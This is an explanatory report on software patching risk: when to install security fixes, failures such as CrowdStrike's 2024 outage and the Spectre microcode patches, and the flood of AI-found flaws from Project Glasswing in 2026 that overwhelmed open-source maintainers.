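| 7 | 6% × 20 = 1.2 | 0.7% × 100 = 0.7 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 5% × 20 = 1.0 | 1.0% × 100 = 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 2% × 20 = 0.4 | 3.0% × 100 = 3.0 | 3.4 |

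The two losses are equal on day 10, so an administrator following the rule would install the patch then. The total loss in the table is lowest on day 7, although Beattie and colleagues describe the crossing point as the time of lowest total loss. Until day 7, each day of waiting removes more patch risk than it adds in attack risk, and afterwards it removes less. With slow attackers, the mistake adds almost nothing to the total loss.

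Waiting until the expected losses from a break-in and a faulty patch are equal does much more harm when attackers use AI to turn a patch into an attack within hours. Suppose the chance of a break-in now reaches 5% by the end of the first day. Each hour of waiting adds about 0.2 hours of expected loss from a break-in and removes only 0.025 hours of expected loss from a faulty patch. The two losses become equal after about 13 hours, when they total 5.4 hours. Installing the patch at once would have reduced the total expected loss to 3.0 hours.

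Testing the patch briefly before installing it is better than either option. If the administrator spends two hours testing it on spare machines and catches half of the possible faults, the expected loss from a faulty patch falls to 1.5 hours. The delay adds about 0.4 hours of expected loss from attacks, for a total of 1.9 hours. When attackers are fast, an organization therefore gains more from a short test than from waiting for others to find the faults. It still needs another way to protect the server if the patch fails the test.

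Beattie and colleagues had data for only one of the two curves. They examined 136 publicly listed flaws from 1999 to 2001, of which 112 had patches. Vendors later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches, about 18%, and three of the replacements were also faulty. Half of the 20 problems were found within 17.5 days, but one took 500 days. The researchers saw the curve of resolved problems bend at 10 and 30 days, and suggested installing patches at one of those times.

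Twenty faulty patches are too few to set such dates precisely. Some of them were mild, such as a Microsoft patch that caused no harm until it conflicted with a service pack four months later. In *Microsoft and Security*, Shostack added that he and his co-authors had not compared how serious the faults were. He also pointed out that administrators remember the bad patches and forget the ones that worked.

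The bigger problem is that the 10-day advice is based on when faults in patches came to light, and the researchers had no good measure of when attacks came. Ten days is now far too long to leave a server unpatched if anyone on the internet can reach it. Beattie and colleagues also remarked, half in jest, that waiting would work much less well if everyone did it, since somebody has to install the patch first and find the faults.

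### How often security fixes go wrong

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) used a much larger sample of 4,080 code changes that fixed 3,094 flaws in 682 open-source projects. Li and Paxson searched each project's history for later changes that referred back to the first fix.

They found more than one change for 22% of the flaws. In 242 cases programmers had made all the changes within 24 hours, and Li and Paxson assumed that these were one repair split into parts. That left 440 flaws, or 14.2% of the total. They read the changes for 50 of these, chosen at random:

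- 26 had an incomplete first fix that left part of the flaw open;
- 17 had a fix that caused a new fault;
- 4 of these had both problems;
- 11 had only harmless follow-up changes, such as added tests.

By this estimate, about 7% of all the flaws had incomplete fixes (0.142 × 26/50) and about 5% had fixes that caused new faults (0.142 × 17/50). Only 50 cases were read by hand, so sampling error widens these figures to roughly 5 to 9% and 3 to 7%. Programmers typically took half a year to finish an incomplete fix and a month to correct one that had caused a new fault.

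Li and Paxson think these rates are too low, because they could find a follow-up only if its author had mentioned the original fix. Under the 24-hour rule, the study also counted a fix as harmless if a team rushed it out in an emergency, broke something and corrected it the same evening. On the other hand, some maintainers may have caught a bad change before any user installed it.

The study did not compare hurried fixes with unhurried ones, so it doesn't show that haste causes faults. Most of these fixes were not especially rushed, as programmers had written 79% of them by the time the flaw became public. Security fixes are also smaller, with a median of 7 lines of code changed, compared with 16 for other bug fixes. Earlier studies of ordinary bug fixes had found error rates from 9% to 25%.

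The data end in December 2016, so the rates may not apply to fixes written by AI. But even if AI-written fixes were as reliable, more of them would mean more faults. At these rates, an organization that installs 2,000 fixes a month would receive about 140 that leave part of the flaw open and 100 that break something.

### The processor patches of January 2018

On 3 January 2018 Intel confirmed that its processors had two flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, that could let attackers read private data. Meltdown affected chips from Intel and one from ARM, while Spectre affected almost every modern computer. The repairs changed operating systems and microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor that its manufacturer can update. Three of these repairs went wrong in different ways.

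A Windows update left some computers with AMD processors unable to start, and on 9 January Microsoft stopped sending it to the affected machines. According to DW's *Microsoft halts AMD chip patches* (2018), AMD said the problem mainly affected its Athlon X2 chips, which were about ten years old. Microsoft resumed the updates after working with AMD on the older processors. Microsoft's *Windows operating system security update for AMD-based devices* describes these as a small subset.

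Intel's microcode caused the second failure. On 11 January the company said that computers with its older chips were restarting more often than normal, and a week later it found the same problem in newer ones. On 22 January it told customers, computer makers and cloud providers to stop installing the patches, as Fortune's *Intel Says the Patch Designed to Fix Flawed Chips Is Faulty* (2018) reports. Intel had worked on the patches for months, so more development time does not guarantee a sound patch if testing misses the conditions in which it fails.

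Many customers had already installed the microcode. Dell, HP and Lenovo planned to return their users to earlier versions, according to CRN's *Microsoft Deploys Windows Update To Help Undo Intel's Troubled Spectre Patch*. Microsoft issued an extra Windows update that disabled only the protection against Spectre variant 2, and it gave advanced users a setting to turn that protection on and off. Microsoft's *Update to disable mitigation against Spectre, Variant 2* warned that the instability could destroy data. As of 25 January, nobody had reported an attack using this variant.

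Removing the protection was sensible, even though it reopened a known flaw, because the patch posed an immediate risk and an attack still seemed unlikely. The number of computers affected by the reboots is unclear. Intel later called the reboots rare in a notice about its own small computers, but gave no figure.

A third, less visible failure came from Microsoft's January update against Meltdown, which set a memory permission incorrectly on 64-bit versions of Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 R2. CERT/CC (2018), a US centre that coordinates reports of flaws, warned that anyone able to run a program on such a machine might be able to read and change everything in its memory, whereas Meltdown only let attackers read memory. Microsoft had a correction by the end of March, but until then customers who had patched promptly were worse off in this respect than those who had not patched.

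### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells a program that watches computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a serious error can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024 the company sent customers a faulty update, and Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. The update was routine, but CrowdStrike had built the delivery system for speed, and the system lacked safeguards that an emergency programme also needs.

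The company changes its sensor in two ways. It releases new versions of the software several times a year, and between releases it sends out small files of "Rapid Response Content" that describe new attack techniques to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the two:

1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a type of rule that could check 21 pieces of information about a program's activity. The sensor supplied only 20.
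2. In the tests and in the first rules that customers received, the 21st check was a wildcard, which accepts anything. The sensor therefore never needed the missing 21st piece, and nothing went wrong.
3. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two new rules, one of which required a particular value in the 21st position.
4. A checking program approved the rule because it also assumed that the sensor would supply 21 pieces.
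5. The sensor looked for the 21st piece, read past the end of its list into memory it should not have touched, and crashed Windows.

A simple test of the new rule on a real Windows computer would very likely have exposed the fault. CrowdStrike skipped that test because it trusted the checking program and because four earlier rules of the same type had worked. Their success was weak evidence, since none of those rules had used the 21st position.

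CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that new versions of the sensor went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But content files went to all customers at once, so those running older software still received the faulty file if their version dated from February 2024 or later. CrowdStrike stresses that the content is configuration data, not code. That seems to be why it released the files with fewer precautions, although the data could crash a computer just as code could.

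CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Machines that connected after that were safe. The withdrawal did little to help machines that had already crashed. The sensor loads early in start-up, so many of them crashed again before they could fetch a correction, and staff had to repair many by hand. By 29 July about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were online again.

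### Staged release and rollback

A staged release sends an update to a small group of machines first, then to larger groups, pausing after each to check for problems. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the machines that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million, and the company would probably have noticed within minutes. CrowdStrike has since staged the release of its content files and let customers decide when and where to install them. It also now tests every new rule and makes the sensor check the length of its list before reading from it.

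Rollback means returning a machine to its previous software version. It worked reasonably well for Intel's microcode because most of the affected computers could still start. CrowdStrike could withdraw its file from its own servers, but machines that were unable to start couldn't download the older version. A rollback plan therefore has to cover machines that are switched off or stuck, which may mean sending someone with a USB drive to each one.

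These two safeguards work best against faults that show themselves quickly. Intel reported the reboots eight days after it confirmed the flaws, so a one-hour trial would probably have missed them. The memory error in Windows 7 caused no crash, so an administrator could have watched a test group for weeks without seeing anything wrong. To find such a fault, someone has to examine the patch or attack a patched machine.

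The choice of test machines matters as well. Suppose an old type of processor makes up 1% of an organization's computers, and a patch stops all of those from starting. If staff pick 20 test machines at random, the chance that at least one has the old processor is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

They would need about 300 random machines to raise the chance to 95%. With a good inventory, they could instead include one machine of each type, which would make the test group smaller and much more likely to reveal the fault.

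### Security measures that slowed hospital care

A fix can also do harm while working as intended. If a hospital makes its computers lock after two idle minutes instead of ten, intruders have fewer chances, but nurses have to log in more often. Choi, Johnson and Lehmann (2019) studied whether such changes affected patients with heart attacks.

US hospitals must report large data breaches to the Department of Health and Human Services, which may then oversee the repairs. The researchers combined those reports with Medicare's measures of care at 3,025 hospitals from 2012 to 2016. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

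estimated effect = change at breached hospitals − change at other hospitals

Suppose the share of heart-attack patients who die within 30 days falls from 15.2% to 15.1% at breached hospitals and from 15.0% to 14.6% at others. The estimated effect of a breach is −0.1 − (−0.4) = +0.3 percentage points. Care at the breached hospitals has still improved, but presumably more slowly than it would have without the breach.

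In the three years after a breach, the time from a patient's arrival to an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) rose by up to 2.7 minutes, a long delay when guidelines call for the test within 10 minutes. The 30-day death rate rose by up to 0.36 percentage points, or 36 extra deaths for every 10,000 heart attacks.

The researchers blamed the repairs that followed the breaches, such as extra login steps, longer passwords and shorter time-outs. An earlier version of the research, *Do Hospital Data Breaches Reduce Patient Care Quality?* (Choi and Johnson, 2019), counted 264 breaches, of which only 23 involved hacking. Most of the others were lost or stolen records and devices, or staff looking at files they had no right to see. New login rules are more likely than a missing laptop to delay an electrocardiogram a year after a breach.

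However, the researchers did not observe those rules directly. They knew which hospitals had reported a breach but not what each one changed afterwards. Johnson acknowledged in Vanderbilt University's *Data breach fixes could impact patient care* (2019) that they could not tell which measures were responsible.

In the earlier version, the breached hospitals also had nearly twice as many beds as the others, and about 40% were major teaching hospitals, compared with 9%. The method accounts for differences that stay constant, but it can't fully account for those that change. If a large hospital was installing a new records system, for example, the confusion could have caused both the breach and the slower care. The two groups had followed similar trends in the years before a breach, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

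Johnson argued that the timing pointed to the repairs, because hospitals discover breaches late and take more time to respond. But Medicare reports each death rate as a 36-month average, so a bad year affects three years of figures, which makes them weak evidence about timing. The averaging also makes the result harder to believe. Choi and Johnson found a rise of 0.34 points one year after a breach. For a three-year average to rise that much, the death rate would have to be about 0.5 points higher in both the year of the breach and the year after, which is a lot to attribute to slower logins.

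The researchers had also considered deaths from pneumonia and heart failure. They chose heart attacks partly because the need for fast treatment made an effect most likely there, and partly because a preliminary analysis had shown a correlation with breaches. Choosing an outcome after seeing some of the results makes a chance finding more likely to look significant.

*Hospital Productivity After Data Breaches* (Lee and Choi, 2021) found no significant change in the productivity of Californian hospitals after a breach. This is only weak evidence against the earlier result. The sample included 31 breaches, and the study measured productivity as the money value of a hospital's output, which could easily stay the same while patients waited longer for a test.

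The delay in electrocardiograms is the more believable finding, because slower access to computers could cause it. The estimate of extra deaths is much less certain. A hospital can act without settling the question, because it can time how long staff take to reach a patient's record before and after a change. Johnson also suggested an emergency option that gives staff immediate access to the information when a life is at risk.

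### When it is safe to move fast

Quick patching is safest for a server that is open to the internet, runs the same software as many others and has a tested way to restore the old version. Attackers are likely to reach such a server first, so delay is risky. If it is one of several that share the work, staff can patch one, watch it for an hour and then patch the rest while the service keeps running.

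An organization can often arrange these conditions before an emergency. It can keep an inventory and a test group that covers every type of machine, and it can practise restoring a computer that won't start. It can also ask its vendors whether they release updates in stages, and whether customers can delay the content files that arrive automatically. CrowdStrike's customers could control when they received software updates but not content updates, and many of them probably didn't know this until 19 July.

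A team also needs another way to block attacks in case it has to remove a patch, because removing it restores the original flaw. Without one, the team may have to choose between an unstable machine and a vulnerable one. Beattie and colleagues left out the option of switching the service off, arguing that an organization that can do without a service probably shouldn't be running it. That is too strict for an emergency, when losing a service for a day may be much less harmful than a break-in.

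More caution makes sense for machines that attackers cannot easily reach and whose failure would hurt people immediately, such as the computers in an emergency department. Staff can try a new login rule on one ward's computers for a few shifts and measure the delay it causes before extending it to the others. If the flaw is too dangerous to leave open that long, they can first disconnect the computers from the internet and from any part of the hospital's network that the computers don't need.

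## AI that finds flaws, and the head start given to defenders in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organizations access so that they could repair important software before attackers had a comparable tool. Project Glasswing was an emergency security programme for a large part of the software industry, and nobody could predict exactly when attackers would have such a tool.

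The launch partners listed in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source organizations, including $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports Log4j. The free use was worth up to 25 times as much as the donations to open-source organizations, whose volunteers would have to deal with many of the results.

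### What the model could do

By the time of the announcement, Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been there for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD could use the flaw to crash it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the mistake.

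Flaws found in the Firefox browser allow a rough comparison between Mythos Preview and an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, reported that Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in two weeks, and that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one release, Firefox 150. That is about 12 times as many, but Mozilla may also have searched for longer or covered more of the code.

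The best outside evidence comes from the British government's AI Security Institute. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes two kinds of test. In the first, the model had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

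The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be chance. But in 3 of 10 attempts the newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had completed before.

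These networks were easier targets than most real ones because nobody was defending them and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but the institute could not say how the model would do against good defences.

### Whether other models could do the same

The security writer Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than other models. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he also complained that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it. If other models were equally good, attackers could already use them, so the head start was much shorter than Anthropic believed.

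Some evidence supports this objection. The Australian Signals Directorate had already warned that cheap, freely downloadable models could reproduce many of Mythos Preview's discoveries. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* describes a flaw in OpenSSL that another company, AISLE, found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that many public models could find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

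However, reproducing a discovery is easier than making it, because a researcher who knows where a flaw is can show a cheap model the right page of code, whereas an attacker may have to search millions of lines. Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack. The institute's simulation tested whether a model could carry out a long series of steps, and in April Mythos Preview was clearly ahead. Schneier's objection is therefore stronger for finding flaws than for carrying out whole attacks.

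Even that lead was unlikely to last. Fortune (2026) reported in April that other AI companies were producing models with similar abilities. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the institute shortened its estimate of how long AI cyber abilities took to double from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then both substantially exceeded the faster trend.

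### How long the head start lasted

On 5 May Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said organizations had 6 to 12 months to fix their software before Chinese models matched Mythos, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities*. Digital Today reports that he based this estimate on how far he thought Chinese models were behind Anthropic's.

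Six to 12 months from the day he spoke is November 2026 to May 2027. But if Chinese models are that far behind, the count should start when Anthropic had the model, which was 7 April at the latest. That puts the deadline between October 2026 and April 2027.

The estimate also assumes that attackers would have to wait for a Chinese model, but they might misuse an American one instead. In May Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos. By October it was selling Claude Opus 5.5 to the public with safeguards that blocked most cyber work, as *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains. In a test of 50 tasks reported in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), the safeguards stopped every attempt by an ordinary user at the first request. The same model completed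 34 of the tasks without them, so only the safeguards kept attackers from using its skills.

Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, nobody can rely on the company's safeguards. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The weights came out one day short of six months after Amodei's estimate and almost seven months after Glasswing began.

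Moonshot had tried to limit misuse by removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model scored 33%. People who have the weights can train the model further and may be able to restore some of what Moonshot removed.

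Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on one test makes the early end of Amodei's range look much more realistic than the late end, though it does not prove that the model equals Mythos Preview, especially in long attacks. An organization that had planned to finish its repairs by spring 2027 should assume that some attackers already have a capable model that no company supervises.

Defenders can still have better tools after the deadline, because the leading models keep improving. If abilities doubled every 4.7 months, the best models would be ahead of one that trailed by 6 to 12 months by a factor of:

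- 2^(6/4.7) = 2.4 for a lag of 6 months
- 2^(12/4.7) = 5.9 for a lag of 12 months

The institute was unsure whether the recent jump was part of a new trend, so these factors are only a rough guide. A better model would help defenders find the remaining flaws first, but they would still have to fix them.

### What companies found in their own software

After a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high-severity or critical. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them in those two groups. In October Anthropic reported that the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July. Its own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 verified flaws by October. More than 33,000 of all these flaws were high-severity or critical.

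The partners' figure comes from a survey that only some of them answered. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, but partners with a lot to report may have been more likely to reply. The totals count flaws found, and Anthropic did not publish a corresponding total for flaws fixed.

David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, had raised this problem in April. He told Fortune (2026) that organizations already found flaws every day, and "we actually have a pile of them that we just don't fix".

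Companies can move quickly when they repair their own code. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool called Claude Security, its business customers used an ordinary public model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. In November Anthropic reported that it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). In both cases the organization that learned of a flaw had the authority and staff to fix it, whereas fixes to open-source projects depend on volunteers who work outside that organization.

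### Two counts of open-source fixes

Outsiders can follow the open-source work because Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of totals and a ledger with an entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. Until the details are safe to publish, an entry mainly shows a hash, a string of characters calculated from the full description of the flaw. Once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the hash to check that the company hasn't changed the text.

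The table compares the dashboard in November with the figures for May that Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Garrity recorded.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates the models had produced | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

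Over five and a half months, the share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6% to 12%, but the number waiting for one tripled to 4,458. Maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month, while the total reported to them grew by about 650 a month. At that rate of patching, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

The security company VulnCheck, where Garrity works, published a much lower number of fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 ledger entries marked as fixed, 15 more than in September. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the rest of the ledger's 7,349 entries:

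- 4,866 that Anthropic has reported to maintainers and that the ledger does not mark as fixed;
- 193 that it has not yet reported;
- 1,654 duplicates;
- 419 that it has withdrawn.

Anthropic's figure of 629 and the ledger's 217 are probably compatible. Anthropic usually waits about 45 days after a patch before it reveals which flaw the patch fixed, so the ledger may not yet mark recent patches as fixed. Some maintainers also repair flaws without announcing it. Garrity's own records contain 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice the 217 that the ledger marks as fixed, so the ledger is clearly out of date.

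VulnCheck also misreads the sudden increase in duplicates as a sign that other people had found the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the duplicates show that Anthropic had recorded, and sometimes reported, the same flaw twice.

The 217 entries marked as fixed are 0.6% of all candidates, but most candidates had never reached a maintainer who could fix them. The 629 patches are 12% of the flaws reported, which is a fairer measure of how the repairs are going, but still low.

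The ledger also leaves out most of Glasswing. It omits the flaws that Microsoft, Cisco and other partners find and quietly patch in their own software (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026). The ledger is good evidence of how open-source projects cope with many reports at once, but it can't show whether the whole programme succeeded or how many attacks the patches prevented. VulnCheck knows of attacks on only 2 of the 442 published flaws, but early repairs could be part of the reason.

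### Anthropic's explanation for the gap

In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most maintainers were still within the 90 days they normally get before Anthropic publishes a flaw. Anthropic was also missing some patches that maintainers released without an announcement. Finally, it was adding reports to a system that was already overloaded.

The first reason no longer explains much, because the 90 days for every flaw that Anthropic had reported by 22 May had ended by the end of August. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 flaws, 967 (61%) would still have lacked a patch in November. Some of the 967 may have turned out to be duplicates or harmless. Patches missing from the count could also make the gap look larger than it is, but nobody knows how many there are. The shortage of people is therefore the most convincing of the three reasons, and the dashboard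 shows where it has the most effect.

### Where fixes stall

The first delay comes before anyone contacts a maintainer. Six outside security firms try to reproduce each candidate flaw and judge how serious it is. By 2 November they had reviewed 6,376. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 straight to maintainers, which left about 28,000 candidates, three quarters of the total, unreviewed and unreported. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human capacity to validate findings as the company's bottleneck.

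The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed. This rate overstates the share of reports that would lead to a useful patch, because it includes bugs that others had already reported and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix because attackers cannot normally reach that part of the code. The model also tended to rate flaws as too severe. By May the firms had checked 1,752 flaws that it rated high-severity or critical, and they agreed with that rating for only 62%.

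Of the 6,009 flaws the firms had confirmed, Anthropic had reported 1,862 to maintainers. It attributes some of the delay to limited capacity. But only 193 ledger entries were still waiting for a report, so many of the unreported flaws were probably duplicates or already known.

Anthropic can avoid these delays by sending unreviewed findings directly to projects that ask for them, but the maintainers then have to check them. In early October it said it had sent nearly 5,000 such reports. By November it had lowered the total to 3,225 after removing duplicates and withdrawn findings. Maintainers had presumably spent time on many of the reports it removed.

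Much of this work can be wasted. The project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the 34 that were public by early November, it had rejected 19, confirmed 6 as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess 9. It had therefore rejected 76% of the reports it had decided on, whereas the review firms confirmed 94.2% of theirs, though one well-tested program is a small sample. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, which describes the service that now sends unreviewed reports, recommends the service only for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

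Maintainers then have to write the patch, which takes two weeks on average for a high-severity or critical flaw, according to Anthropic. The 5,087 reports went to 680 projects, or about 7.5 each, so a maintainer who fixed one flaw at a time and took two weeks on each would need 15 weeks. Many also receive reports from other people. The Atlantic Council notes that the rate of security reports to curl has doubled in a year. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, and by November maintainers had not responded to 29% of its reports.

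AI can propose patches too, but somebody who knows the program has to check them. Two software companies, 1Password and Veracode, have warned that AI-written patches can introduce new security risks, according to The Hacker News. A volunteer who accepts such a patch without reading it may introduce the kind of fault that Li and Paxson found in patches written by people.

Finally, a patch has to reach the people who run the software. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the project releases a fix, and warns that users may not have installed it. If the software is a component of other programs, the fix may have to pass through several suppliers first, as it did with Log4j. There is no public count of how many machines have received the fixes from Glasswing.

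This last delay can make some users less safe for a while. Perhaps no attacker knew about a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, but a public patch can reveal it to them. People who update quickly benefit from the discovery, while those who update slowly may face an attack that would otherwise have happened later or not at all.

Anthropic plans to shorten the disclosure period for high-severity and critical flaws to 30 days in January 2027, EconoTimes reports. That would give attackers less time to discover a flaw independently while it is still secret, and it might push maintainers to act sooner. But a project that needs two weeks to fix each of three serious flaws would take six weeks if it fixed them one at a time. Unless Anthropic grants extensions, it could publish details of flaws that have no patch.

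### More patches to install

Large vendors had the staff to patch many more of the flaws being discovered, so their customers received more updates. By May, a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. In October, Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft attributed the volume to language models.

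Glasswing caused only part of the increase in published flaws. Anthropic is credited with 442 of them, about 0.5% of the 93,450 that VulnCheck counted worldwide by 9 November. The true share is probably higher, because partners do not always disclose which tool found a flaw, but many other people were also using AI to search for flaws. Epoch AI, a research organization, studied flaws reported by 21 large organizations. It thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains some of the increase there, but it does not rule out other causes.

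The Next Web reports that Oracle responded by releasing patches for critical flaws every month instead of every quarter. If Oracle's programmers finish fixes at a steady rate, the average wait between finishing a fix and releasing it fell from a month and a half to about two weeks, and the longest wait fell from three months to one. But customers who want every fix promptly now have to test and install Oracle's updates 12 times a year instead of 4.

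Administrators have less extra work than the number of fixed flaws suggests, because vendors usually bundle many fixes into one update. An administrator does not have to install Microsoft's 1,400 fixes one by one. But a fault in a single fix may force the administrator to remove or postpone the whole bundle. As the bundles grow, testing them on a few machines first becomes more important.

### Who had to wait

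Anthropic chose its first partners mainly because many other organizations depended on their software. When Microsoft repairs Windows, a hospital that runs it benefits without using Mythos Preview itself. Starting with these partners was probably the quickest way to protect many people, and keeping the first group small also made the model less likely to leak.

Project Glasswing at first left out organizations whose specialized equipment or in-house programs no large vendor was going to repair. On 2 June, eight weeks after the launch, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organizations would join. *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organisations* (Tarre, 2026) reports that they were in more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. If the head start lasted from 7 April to the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights,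 these organizations missed at least a quarter of it.

Other security teams waited longer for a Mythos model. From April, vetted professionals could apply to use Anthropic's public models with fewer safeguards, and on 6 October Anthropic added Mythos 5.1 to that scheme. A team accepted that day had 29 days before anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. The safeguards at the scheme's basic "Defense" level still blocked 46 of the 50 tasks in the test of Opus 5.5, and teams that wanted to try attacks on their own systems had to qualify for a higher level.

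Most small businesses, schools and local governments had no security team that could have used the model. They benefited from the head start only through other people's patches, and only if they installed them before attackers could exploit the flaws.

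## Choosing what to fix first: from severity scores to the three-day limit of June 2026

By the summer of 2026, AI was helping people find flaws faster than most organizations could install patches, so organizations had to decide which flaws could wait. Many teams had long relied on severity scores, which do not show whether attackers will use a flaw. On 10 June, CISA told US federal civilian agencies to answer four other questions instead, and to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days.

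### How many flaws attackers use

Each publicly recorded flaw gets a CVE number so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 of them for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker had counted 97,664 by the next morning. Either figure is about double the 48,150 recorded in all of 2025. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reported on 1 July that the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, was predicting only about 66,000 for the whole year.

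VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws. If that rate holds for all the flaws recorded by mid-November, attackers will exploit about 1,400 of them. For 2025, VulnCheck found 422 exploited flaws among more than 40,000 new ones, or about 1%, according to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*.

Such shares tend to be too low for recent flaws, because attackers have not yet had time to exploit some of them. In the first half of 2026, half of the exploited flaws had their first confirmed attack within 80 days of disclosure, down from 120 days a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *AI finds plenty of security flaws*. The rest took longer, so some flaws published in the autumn will join the list in 2027.

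The Next Web reports that the number of published flaws rose by 45% from one half-year to the next, while the number of exploited flaws rose by only 10%, to 495. Google's researchers use a narrower count that shows faster growth. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that they found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, a rise of about two thirds in the monthly rate. In both counts, attackers used only a small fraction of the flaws that defenders had to sort.

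### How many flaws organizations can fix

In a series of reports called *Prioritization to Prediction*, the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, and Kenna Security, which sold software for ranking flaws, found that a typical organization closed about one in ten of its open flaws each month. Large organizations did no better than small ones, presumably because they had more machines to fix as well as more staff.

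An organization with 10,000 open flaws would therefore fix about 1,000 in a month, while new ones appeared. Kenna had a commercial interest in showing that nobody could fix everything, but the Log4Shell and Glasswing backlogs are consistent with that claim. If attackers will use only about 140 of the 10,000, the organization has more than enough capacity to fix those, but nobody knows in advance which ones they are.

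### What a severity score leaves out

To produce a CVSS score, an assessor answers a fixed set of questions about a flaw. Can an attacker reach it over a network? Does the attacker need an account, or need a user to click on something? How much could the attacker read, change or shut down? A formula turns the answers into a number from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high, and scores of 9.0 and above as critical.

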